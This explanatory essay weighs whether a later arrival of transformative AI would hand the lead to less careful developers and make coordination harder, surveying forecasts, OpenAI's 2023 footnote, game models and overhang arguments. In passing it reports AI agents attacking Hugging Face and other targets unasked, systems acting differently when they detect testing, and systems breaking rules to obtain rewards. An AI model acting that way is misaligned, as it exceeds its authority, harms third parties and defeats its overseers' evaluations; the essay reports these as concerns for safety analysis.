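# Would a later arrival of transformative AI put less careful actors in the lead and make coordination harder?

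## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many people who worry about its dangers would like it to arrive later, because they expect extra years to bring more safety research, better institutions and clearer evidence of the risks. An old objection is that in ten or twenty years, the companies and governments that lead AI development now may have lost the lead to others that care less about safety. That could also make it harder for rivals to agree on limits.

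In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland, posting as elifland in *Forecasting thread* (2022), asked the readers of two online forums how the risk from AI changes with the date on which it arrives, and added his own answer. He put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, roughly human extinction or a loss as permanent, at about 50%. The other half he divided among three ways for things to go well:

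- Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and common-sense safety efforts are enough (10%).
- Researchers solve alignment mostly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs in aligning stronger ones, and without much aid from governance (20%).
- Researchers do the same hard technical work with very strong help from coordination, which slows development and gives them a long stretch with systems that are useful to study but too weak to cause a catastrophe (20%).

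Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Lifland thought that if this is easy, the arrival date hardly matters. If technical work has to succeed mostly alone, more time probably helps because the field of safety researchers has longer to grow, though on some assumptions a longer wait means less time with strong systems. If success depends on coordination, he was unsure whether more time helps or hurts. It might produce "a more hostile regime for coordination" if the leading actors did not care about alignment at all. He judged the effect "slightly positive" because a longer wait probably goes with more warning shots.

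Lifland stated the objection and its best-known reply in neighbouring sentences, gave no evidence for either, and labelled the whole answer exploratory. By his estimates, two fifths of the good outcomes come through coordination, so it matters whether a later arrival would make coordination easier or harder.

### What the words mean

A timeline is the time until transformative AI arrives, and a longer timeline means a later arrival. Writers differ on what has to arrive. Lifland wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, but he did not define it, and a reader asked him which definition he was using. AI might match people at most desk work some years before it transforms the world, so forecasts of "the timeline" can concern different dates depending on whether they are for AGI or transformative AI. Journalists often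 treat the two terms as one, as in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed is a separate matter from the timeline. AI could arrive in 2050 and far exceed human ability within months, or arrive soon and take a decade to do so.

The leader is the company or state with the most capable AI. Its lead is the time its nearest rival needs to match it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Followers save time by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and by copying methods the leader has already shown to work. A lead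 therefore depends partly on how much the leader lets others see.

Coordination means that rivals limit speed or risk together, by agreement, under shared rules or by matching each other's restraint. People usually describe the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied this idea to an appeal whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among others, acknowledged that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

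Lifland's worry is about that last condition. A lab that fears misaligned AI gains a lower chance of disaster from a joint slowdown, so it has a reason to look for a deal that makes restraint safe. A lab without that fear sees the same deal mostly as lost time. It might still sign to hold back a faster rival or in exchange for something else, such as a trade concession. But because it doesn't face the dilemma, it is harder to bargain with than a lab that wants a way out.

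A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that gives actors evidence of a larger danger. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it similarly, as a public display of misalignment that is not existential, and adds that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no meaningful ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020) counts an event only if it changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers. Under that definition every warning shot changes people's outlook, so there is no point in asking whether warning shots do. It is better to define the term by the event and then look at how people respond.

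In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, along with other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He conceded that it is easy to dismiss, because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

### Slow progress and deliberate slowdowns

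AI can arrive late because of slow progress or a deliberate slowdown. Slow progress means the technology proves harder or more expensive to develop than its developers hoped, and nobody chooses the delay. In a deliberate slowdown, some or all developers hold back.

In the 2026 debate, holding back AI development is called "pacing". Amodei uses the term to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He says it does not mean halting training. ChinaTalk applies the term to limits on compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) and on the use of AI to automate AI research. It does not count a rule that makes labs hold finished models back for testing, because capabilities inside the labs would keep growing.

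Slowdowns also differ in who takes part. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei's September essay outlines wider participation, first by frontier companies in democratic countries and then through a global arrangement that includes authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, would go much further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries in the meantime.

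The cause of a delay matters because it determines who loses time. Technical difficulty delays everyone, though not equally. A partial slowdown delays only those who join, and careful actors are the most likely to join. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace reports the worry that criticism of AI developers will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and "the reckless ones will get there first." Even a six-week slowdown would put a careless rival in the lead if that rival were five weeks behind. Slow technical progress can also change who leads, but it does so over years, as companies rise and fall and countries build up chip industries.

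### Learning that AI is late and making it late

Suppose a forecaster learns for certain that transformative AI will not arrive before 2045. She should revise her estimate of the risk, partly because of the extra years and partly because the late date is evidence about what kind of world she is in.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which the research group calls a rough note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and describes how much else differs between them. By 2045, on the note's account, AI has long been part of the economy, the safety community has had twenty more years to think, and China is about as likely as the United States to be in the lead. Takeoff is also probably slower, because if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AI arrives late and then also improves slowly. But alignment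 could be harder. Today's models learn first from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align, and AI that arrives late is more likely to rely on some other technique.

A law that delayed AI until 2045 would allow more years of research and give other actors time to take the lead, but it would not make the technology any harder to build. In the extreme case where takeoff speed alone decides whether things go well, and technical difficulty alone decides takeoff speed, forecasters would be right to call late-arrival worlds safer, because late arrival would be evidence that the technology is hard to build. The law would still not make the outcome any safer. Statisticians call the forecasters' reasoning conditioning on late arrival, and they call causing the delay by law an intervention.

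A commenter in elifland's thread on the LessWrong forum gave two possible reasons AGI might not arrive until 2042. It might simply have been hard to build, or a frightening accident in 2025 might have led to a ban that held for fifteen years, until North Korea built AGI anyway. The commenter thought the second world carried more risk because AI would be cheaper to make by then, and takeoff would be faster because of an overhang, meaning computing power that developers could have used earlier but did not. The commenter was very unsure about any estimate for late arrivals.

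Lifland's answer mixes the two senses. He asks about "extending timelines", which is an intervention, but leans towards thinking it would help because longer timelines are "associated with" more warning shots, which is a correlation. Whether extending timelines would lead to more warning shots depends on how it is done. A slowdown that leaves capable systems in wide use for longer gives them more chances to fail in public, while a ban that keeps such systems from existing gives them hardly any.

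### Careless actors and bad governments

Concern about alignment is an actor's willingness to give up speed or profit to lower the risk of misaligned AI. It is separate from good political values. An autocrat may fear losing control of his own AI systems, while a company in a liberal democracy may dismiss the risk as unrealistic.

The resulting harms differ as well. Carelessness makes it more likely that AI systems pursue ends of their own and push people aside, while bad values make it more likely that AI obeys someone who should not be giving it orders. An earlier essay by Amodei also separated these harms, judging by Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, which lists AI seizing power and autocracies using it for repression as two dangers. Forethought separates them too. It expects longer timelines to bring more Chinese influence, which it thinks would make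 a future without AI takeover less valuable, but it thinks the risk of takeover is quite likely lower if AI comes late. Its case against long timelines therefore gives no direct support to the fear that late leaders will neglect alignment.

Holden Karnofsky described two frames that pull in these directions in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, on his blog Cold Takes. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building AI too fast or too recklessly, and the remedy is to cooperate and take time. The "competition" frame emphasises who builds it first. Karnofsky takes both seriously but fears that people will overrate competition, partly because beating the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding a shared accident. People who think alignment is very hard favour caution, while those who think it is easy care more about who controls the technology. Experts disagree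 about the risk. In an informal survey that Karnofsky cites, sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk, some respondents gave less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future, and others gave more than 95%.

Arguments about China often treat the two properties as one. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, since otherwise "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead." But "authoritarian" describes a government and "unpaced" describes conduct, so whether Chinese developers would stay unpaced is an empirical question that the character of their government does not settle. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* identifies another confusion. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough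 and got no clear answer. In her view, commentators combine talent, electricity, data and commercial uptake into one impression of a rival about to win, though much of this has little bearing on who has the most capable models.

### Four questions

Lifland's worry comes true only if the delay changes who leads and the new leader cares less about alignment than the old one. A short delay may not change the leader, and a long one could bring in a leader either less or more careful than the company it displaces. Nationality and form of government are poor substitutes for evidence about what an actor will give up for safety.

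How companies behave in a race matters just as much. If competition forces even worried companies to cut corners, replacing them with unworried ones does less harm than it seems to. But if concern still restrains a leader when rivals are close behind, it matters a great deal who leads.

The remaining reply, which tipped Lifland towards "slightly positive", depends on whether warning shots change what rivals do. Some recent theory gives reason to doubt that they do. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot has no decisive effect on a race unless it also changes what the racers stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make them liable for disasters. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a lab may distrust a rival's warning because it suspects the rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

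## The case that a later arrival favours less careful leaders

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its AGI strategy, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that many people at the company think the safest combination is an early arrival of AGI with a slow takeoff. The alternatives it considered were a late arrival, a fast takeoff, or both. Readers discussed the footnote in the LessWrong thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. The strategy itself is cautious, and in it OpenAI says that it will act as if the risks are existential and that the most advanced developers may at some point need to limit how fast the compute for new models grows.

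The footnote gives three reasons. Shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination", they probably lead to a slower takeoff because less unused compute has piled up, and a slower takeoff leaves more time to find out by experiment how to make AI safe. The footnote gives no explanation for the first reason, though that reason bears most directly on whether rivals could agree.

Although OpenAI argued for speed, it also wrote in its main text that developers would probably need to slow down together at critical points. Elsewhere, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested two ways this might work. Governments could set up a project that the leading efforts join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

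*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* supplies the missing explanation. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and did not fully accept the conclusion, but they tried to state the case so that Altman would recognise it as his own. They saw only a handful of labs at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them willing to acknowledge the danger and support safety work. These labs were easy to identify because training a leading model takes so much compute. Such a group might manage to agree on a slowdown, which might not be possible among the companies and states that would replace it. The writers concede that for a given speed of takeoff a longer timeline is better, since it adds years of preparation with no drawback. They favour an early arrival because they think it makes a slow takeoff more likely, partly because labs that can coordinate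 can also slow down.

A 2023 LessWrong post, *Are short timelines actually bad?*, responds to the same footnote. It notes that nearly everyone in the AI risk community assumed they were, with very little serious discussion. Three of its four arguments for speed concern who leads. First, if the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have been a bigger player, and "Global coordination seems harder than domestic coordination. A lot harder." The United States might eventually have to come to terms with China anyway, but the post favours getting as much experience with powerful systems as possible before then. Second, the companies in front happened to respect safety, and it would be good to keep them there. Third, leaders set an example, and OpenAI's hesitation over releasing GPT-4 might have made it easier to shame companies that rushed. The fourth argument, the compute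 overhang, concerns the speed of takeoff.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a related worry about slowdowns that safety advocates cause. As AI Impacts summarises it, their efforts would mostly slow progress in the United States. Everyone's survival would then depend on the competence of people elsewhere, and those people's values would determine the future.

### The mechanism, step by step

Put together, these arguments describe a chain of events.

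1. More actors become able to build leading models. Chips get cheaper, know-how spreads, profits attract investors, and staff leave to found labs of their own. The leaders welcome some of this. In OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, the company argues that AI at around today's level "should diffuse everywhere".
2. Leads shrink, and with them the leader's freedom to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how a company that is ahead can spend its lead on extra precautions until a competitor catches up.
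3. Newcomers overtake some of the early leaders. The longer the wait, the more chances they have, and the more likely it is that one of them is a state or a company from another country.
4. The newcomers do not inherit the early leaders' concern, which came from particular founders and staff and from rules that they wrote. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to a charter clause about helping other developers with safety instead of racing them in the late stages, to a cap on investors' returns, and to a nonprofit with the power to override commercial interests. Nothing obliges a company founded in 2035, or a defence ministry, to adopt anything of the kind.
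5. Any agreement must now cover more parties and cross borders. American labs answer to one government that can make rules for all of them. American and Chinese labs do not.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose each party to a pause has a 95% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, and one defector is enough to end it. The pause then has about a 77% chance of surviving with five parties and about 36% with twenty. Real defections are not independent, and a pause can survive a defector that is years behind, so the number of parties could have a much weaker effect than this.

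A later arrival could also make compliance harder to check. Cheating currently requires a huge data centre, but Bostrom imagines a pause that holds until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade hardware, at which point nobody could govern it.

The first three steps need only time, but a deliberate slowdown could speed them up. Bostrom writes that a pause might backfire by moving work to "less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states". He also considers a pause that exempts national security, which would move development towards the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. He calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

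The fourth step would also affect people outside the labs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that by 2045 the safety community might lack good ways to spend the resources it had built up, if leading AI development had moved to China. So the extra years might produce a larger safety movement with less access to whoever is building the most capable AI.

### The compute overhang

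A delay might also make takeoff faster. If labs stop training larger models while chipmakers carry on, cheap compute accumulates unused. Suppose the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years. After a ten-year halt, a lab could immediately train a model with 32 times the compute of its last one at the same price. It might then make advances in months that would otherwise have taken years. Once the first alarming systems appeared, rivals and governments would have less time to reach an agreement before the first uncontrollable ones.

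A ban on large training runs is the most obvious way to create such an overhang, but a sudden advance in chip technology or a rush of new capital could also create one. The philosopher Toby Ord does not favour haste, because he thinks humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy it would need to build superintelligence. But in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he warns that a moratorium could let compute accumulate and leave many actors just below the forbidden level, ready to race when the ban ends. The overhang would then also worsen the first and second steps of the chain, because a leader held at the limit loses its lead as everyone else catches up.

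*Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* applies the idea to a late breakthrough. Today's language models descend from a design that Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues introduced in 2017, and developers have had to wait for money and chips to scale it up. If the design had first appeared in 2032, developers could have used the hardware of the 2030s and might have reached something like a "GPT-8" by 2035. According to the post, nobody in 2013 could have predicted that the most powerful AI systems would be language models, so alignment research done long before AGI may concern the wrong kind of system. If so, an extra decade of waiting adds to the overhang and contributes little to safety.

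One reader commenting on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* thought the footnote had this backwards, because developers in 2023 could still spend far more on compute than they did. If AGI had arrived almost at once, that unused spending capacity would have been a large overhang. Another reader replied that OpenAI was probably thinking of AGI arriving after ten years of delay, when it might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

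Both readers can be right, because the size of the overhang depends on what causes the delay. When progress is slow, labs use new compute as it arrives, so little accumulates, while a ten-year halt leaves a great deal unused. So the overhang is mostly an argument against halts. It applies to slow technical progress only if one missing idea is holding back progress, as in the 2032 example, and the first reader thought many people expected methods to improve more smoothly than that.

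The argument also supports only some ways of going faster. Higher spending uses up the overhang, but publishing new methods does not, and it helps followers catch up. A commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* pointed out that someone can accept the overhang argument and still ask labs to publish less. Making more chips adds to the available compute, so a reader of the footnote asked why anyone worried about an overhang would raise money for chip manufacturing, as Altman was doing. Some suspected that the footnote justified what OpenAI wanted to do anyway, but someone recalled that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4's release to avoid accelerating the race. The argument could be sound whatever OpenAI's motives, but the company had a commercial interest in believing it.

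OpenAI has since stopped expecting AGI to come as a sudden breakthrough and now describes a continuous process of small improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If takeoff will be gradual whenever it comes, AGI does not need to arrive early to make it so. The overhang argument would then matter mainly for a long halt, which could interrupt the process.

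### Trading time now for time later

Even if a delay creates an overhang and so shortens takeoff, it adds time before takeoff. The case for an early arrival therefore depends on time during takeoff being more useful than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that it is, on the grounds that researchers learn most from experiments on very powerful systems, regulators respond to what they can see, and the public adapts to AI by using it.

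A commenter on that post roughly estimated that if better chips account for about half of AI progress, and chips keep improving during a pause, a pause that adds six months before takeoff would remove about three months during it. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research. In that case, the three lost months would be worth thirty months before takeoff, and the pause would not be worthwhile. The answer depends entirely on these figures, and neither commenter gave evidence for them.

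Bostrom reaches a similar recommendation with a more elaborate model. For many of its settings, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. But he assumes that safety work speeds up sharply once systems capable of AGI exist, because researchers can then study those systems directly and use them to help with the work. He also counts only the interests of people alive today, who go on dying of disease and old age while they wait. That pushes his answer towards speed for reasons unrelated to who leads.

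Another commenter objected that developers can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. They can only choose whether to speed up development. The commenter guessed that speeding up would lower humanity's odds of survival from 1% to 0% if fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, but raise them from 5% to 50% if overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky. If both worlds are equally likely, speeding up raises the overall odds from 3% to 25%. That gain depends heavily on the 50% guess, since a guess of 6% would leave the overall odds at 3%.

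### What has to be true of the leaders

Like Lifland's worry, this case holds only if the delay replaces today's leaders with less careful ones. It also depends on whether the leaders' care changes what rivals do.

The argument depends on today's leaders being unusually careful, but its proponents claim this only tentatively. The two writers who reconstructed OpenAI's case call it "at least plausible" that current labs are unusually cautious. They add that this might not hold if awareness of AI risk grows a lot, in which case a company founded in 2035 could be more careful than one founded in 2015. The 2023 post relies on Altman's public remark that the worst case is "lights out for all of us", which its writer took to be sincere because it seemed bad for business. A commenter replied that such remarks reassure employees who care about safety, and that many of those employees had already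 left OpenAI. If so, a leading company can become less concerned about safety without losing its lead.

How likely the leaders are to lose their position depends on how long the delay lasts. One commenter on the 2023 post thought China's rise mattered if the alternative was AGI in thirty years, but not so much if it was ten. Another put the American lead at several years and worried more about American companies racing each other. In 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the lead at six to seven months. Neither estimate is precise, but if both were roughly right, a lead can shrink a great deal in three years.

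A perishable lead also weakens the case for a slow takeoff, the other half of OpenAI's preferred combination. Followers catch up during a slow takeoff as well as before it, and they have more reason to try once it starts because they can see how much there is to gain. Even in the reconstruction of OpenAI's case, a slow takeoff probably involves more actors, and the hope is that an early start will partly make up for this. One commenter weighed the same effects and tentatively preferred the opposite combination, a late arrival with a fast takeoff, because a slow takeoff prolongs the commercial pressure to release unsafe models.

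New competitors may come because someone has shown that AI works and makes money, not simply because time has passed. A reader of OpenAI's footnote thought that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race, which would mean that the same product shortened timelines and made coordination worse. If success attracts rivals, hurrying towards AGI brings them in sooner, and the small group of labs that seemed able to agree soon grows.

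Much then depends on whether a careful leader restrains the others. Proponents cite OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-4 as an example of good influence, while critics cite its release of ChatGPT, within months of that delay, as an example of bad influence. Even if its rivals ignore it, a careful leader can use its lead to take precautions, which may be very valuable if the lead is long. But only that company is then holding back, and it stops doing so when a rival catches up. The claim that an early arrival favours coordination holds only if rivals hold back too.

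In 2023, *Are short timelines actually bad?* favoured slowing AI progress down rather than speeding it up. Its writer was unsure about stopping progress completely for five years, and would probably not have gone back to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. Some of the reasons for slowing down are about research. Work on the inner workings of models was still using networks small enough to run on a laptop, results took years because they build on earlier results, and the field of safety researchers was growing by an estimated 28% a year. The main reason comes from the case for speed, which holds that time during takeoff is the most valuable kind. The writer agreed, but thought that takeoff had already begun, since existing models were good enough for useful experiments on deception. On that view, hurrying in 2015 may have gained valuable time, but by 2023 it was using that time up.

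## The case that a later arrival gives more warning and more preparation

The opposing case is that people would use the extra years to make AI safer. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower that figure by about one percentage point. Progress might slow once researchers have made the easy discoveries, but the number of researchers is growing, and their work becomes more relevant as they learn which techniques the first superintelligence will use. McAleese guessed that these effects combine into a roughly steady decline in risk, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. He called the estimates very uncertain.

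Waiting also has dangers. McAleese distinguishes step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence, from state risks, which accumulate as long as the world is vulnerable to things like asteroids and nuclear war. An aligned superintelligence might end the state risks, so a delay prolongs them. By his figures, a delay is worthwhile if state risks add less than about one percentage point a year. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points, but human-made dangers could add much more. Forethought suggests that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually risky, because early AI could help people engineer pandemics and great powers may be especially likely to fight. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long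 period of ambiguity before AGI, in which states may misjudge one another. But in the same collection, Miles Brundage blames rapid development, because it leads developers to cut corners.

### What people could do with the extra years

If AI fails in public before it becomes very powerful, developers can fix what went wrong, and officials can see evidence of the dangers. In Forethought's picture of 2035, AI at today's level has had a decade to spread, and harms such as AI-generated propaganda may already have appeared. But a long wait could make people less careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent, just as decades without nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence will never fail.

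Some alignment research may also take many years however many people work on it. The alignment researcher Nate Soares illustrates this with a toy model in *a note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. 900 of them are in five-year pieces that many people can work on at the same time. The other 100 are in four pieces that take 25 years each, and adding people does not speed them up. Researchers can finish if AGI is 26 years away, but not if someone brings it forward by two years, even if the other 900 person-years are already complete.

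Soares thinks many people can share the work of observing how existing models behave, but that finding the right concepts for understanding minds is slow. Posting as So8res, he adds that if every promising line of research takes thirty years, recruiting people with new ideas cannot produce the answer sooner than thirty years after the first person started. In reality some lines are shorter than others, so recruits help a little. But some answers may occur only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of an earlier generation. He thinks this has often happened in mathematics and physics.

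A commenter on the toy model objected that its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide up their work, and cited the rapid technical progress made in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, but that many engineers could help once someone finds a workable framework. A third hoped that rough, practical alignment methods would be enough, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Developers would then not need a complete theory, but they would still have to agree not to build systems beyond what those methods could handle.

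Having more people helps with work that can be shared. The effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the safety field's people and much of its money, is growing by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about five to 55 times as large in 2045. The upper figure is hard to believe, and Forethought acknowledges that the movement might fizzle out or drift away from its values. Some projects also need a long time to produce results, such as reaching out to students, supporting junior politicians who may later hold higher office, and building up safety research in China.

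Governments also need time to prepare. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) names three problems that better machine learning cannot solve by itself: keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, reaching a settlement between the United States and China that gives the loser of a race less reason to start a war, and stopping competition from gradually shifting power from people to AI systems. Democracies need time to debate and pass laws, and institutions need time to adjust. Forethought adds that officials who have worked with AI for a decade would probably be better at adopting more advanced systems, and that AI tools might improve their decisions. It considers the spread of AI helpful on balance, but only weakly, because the same tools can spread misinformation and help people make biological weapons.

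Rivals could also use the time to develop ways to check that others are keeping an agreement. Inspections can expose commercial and military secrets, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see finding methods that reveal as little as possible as a central research problem. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, but Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available machines in the long run. Extra years therefore help most if inspection methods are ready while dangerous projects are still large enough to find.

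### Why a later takeoff may be slower

Forethought describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and producing more chips. Better software can run on existing chips almost immediately. A new chip design has to be manufactured first, and producing many more chips means building more factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster processes first. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from better software and could be very quick, while a later one is more likely to depend on chip production and be slower. This adds to the effect of technical difficulty, which makes AI both arrive later and improve more slowly.

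A slower takeoff gives institutions more warning of each problem before they need a solution. Institutions are also more likely to have roughly human-level AI workers for long enough to help find one. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, help train them, and protect important computer systems from attack. These plans work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

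In a 2023 footnote, OpenAI linked a slow takeoff to an early arrival rather than a late one, but its concern was unused compute. Forethought's argument is mostly about what a late arrival would reveal about the technology, so it does not show that a government could make takeoff gentler by delaying AI.

### Years before strong systems and years with them

One argument for an early arrival is that researchers learn most from strong systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, take this point seriously. Researchers may also need AI to do some of the work. OpenAI, for example, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, although it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If alignment research can advance only as fast as AI does, slowing AI would also slow alignment research.

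They answer that slower development also gives researchers more time with strong systems. If racing doubles the speed of AI progress, developers replace each generation of models in half the time, and safety researchers have half as long to study and work with it. They learn less at every level of capability, including the most dangerous. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capabilities. The doubling is only an assumption, but the argument works for any change of pace that affects every stage.

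A delay that comes entirely at the beginning is harder to defend. Suppose researchers would otherwise have one year with weak systems and then one with strong ones. Suppose also that the field starts with 100 people and grows by 25% a year, and that a year of work with strong systems is worth five times as much as a year with weak ones. The table shows what a one-year delay would add.

| | Researcher-years with weak systems | Researcher-years with strong systems | Total value |
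|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 125 | 725 |
| One more year with weak systems | 225 | 156 | 1,005 |
| One more year with strong systems | 100 | 281 | 1,505 |

Both delays help because the field keeps growing during each, but the late delay adds nearly three times as much value as the early one. If an early delay also let unused compute build up, and that compute shortened the later year with strong systems by more than about four months, the early delay would do more harm than good. The two delays are equally useful for the kind of theoretical work Soares has in mind, which doesn't need strong systems.

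This is why some people who want a delay would rather have it late. A commenter on Soares's post thought the most important period is between when people understand the basic shape of AGI and when strong superintelligence arrives, and guessed that each doubling of its length might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Another expected this period never to occur, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of, as they might if an automated search through possible designs produced it. AI's help with research could also come too late. *can we safely automate alignment research* raises the possibility that AI will automate work on its own capabilities before it can do science more broadly, and that much of the time for alignment work will have passed before AI can help with it.

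A late delay also requires developers to be able to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their systems stay below the level of capability they know how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and testing shows how close the systems are to it. But a test is of little use if competition prevents developers from stopping after a bad result. The same is true of methods for supervising AI that work only up to a certain level of capability. Much of the technical research meant to make a race safe therefore depends on developers being able to leave it.

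Developers would also need to know when to stop, and Rendall and colleagues describe current measurements of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. Frontier systems can frequently detect that they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Developers who plan to wait until the last safe moment could easily miss it. Acting earlier gives up some valuable time with strong systems but leaves a margin for error. It also gives governments time to pass the laws and set up the inspections that a later pause would need.

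### Whether a later kind of AI would be harder to align

A long wait could also mean giving up a fairly safe technique. Today's models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing. Forethought thinks this gives them a deep understanding of human values, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. It contrasts them with a hypothetical AI that learns from scratch by trying to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Such a system might be very capable without ever having a reason to learn what people care about.

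A change of technique would also make some earlier research less useful. McAleese's assumption of a steady improvement of one point a year would then be too optimistic for a long delay, though not necessarily for a short one.

Forethought considers this the most convincing reason to think an early arrival might be safer, but still thinks the risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower if AI comes late. One reason for doubt is that a system can understand human values without acting on them. Developers already train models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching goals, and Rendall and colleagues point to recent systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain rewards, even though they had learned from human text. The present approach may still be safer than its successor, but even without a delay, developers could lose some of that advantage as they rely more on rewards.

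### Why rivals might prefer to hold back

Preparation also has to change what rivals do. *Against racing to AGI* mainly argues that even a country that cares only about itself should not race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They change three of these payoffs. If both countries race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because it may not gain enough of an advantage to dominate everyone else. A rival that is only slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. If neither races, each gets 5 instead of 3, because cooperation can reduce the risks and ease military tension. Each country now does best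 by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

The authors chose the numbers to show an order of preference and did not measure them. They leave open whether a country should race if its rival is certain to, but they doubt that any rival is certain to race, and they think one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries.

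They want rivals to agree on safety tests, or on not building AGI for now if the danger is too great. Countries could also work together on safety techniques and on preventing misuse without limiting AI progress. Verification would show whether each party was keeping its promises, and enforcement would penalize those that broke them. They found few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They cite the Cold War as evidence that rivals can cooperate substantially, but do not estimate how likely cooperation on AI is.

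Countries might also gain some time through deterrence, by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this because it could lead to war and would not stop progress in algorithms or chips. A long standoff might even make alignment harder, since each country would want AI systems that were good at gaining power over its rivals. Ten years of delay under such threats would be much less useful for safety than the same time spent on joint research.

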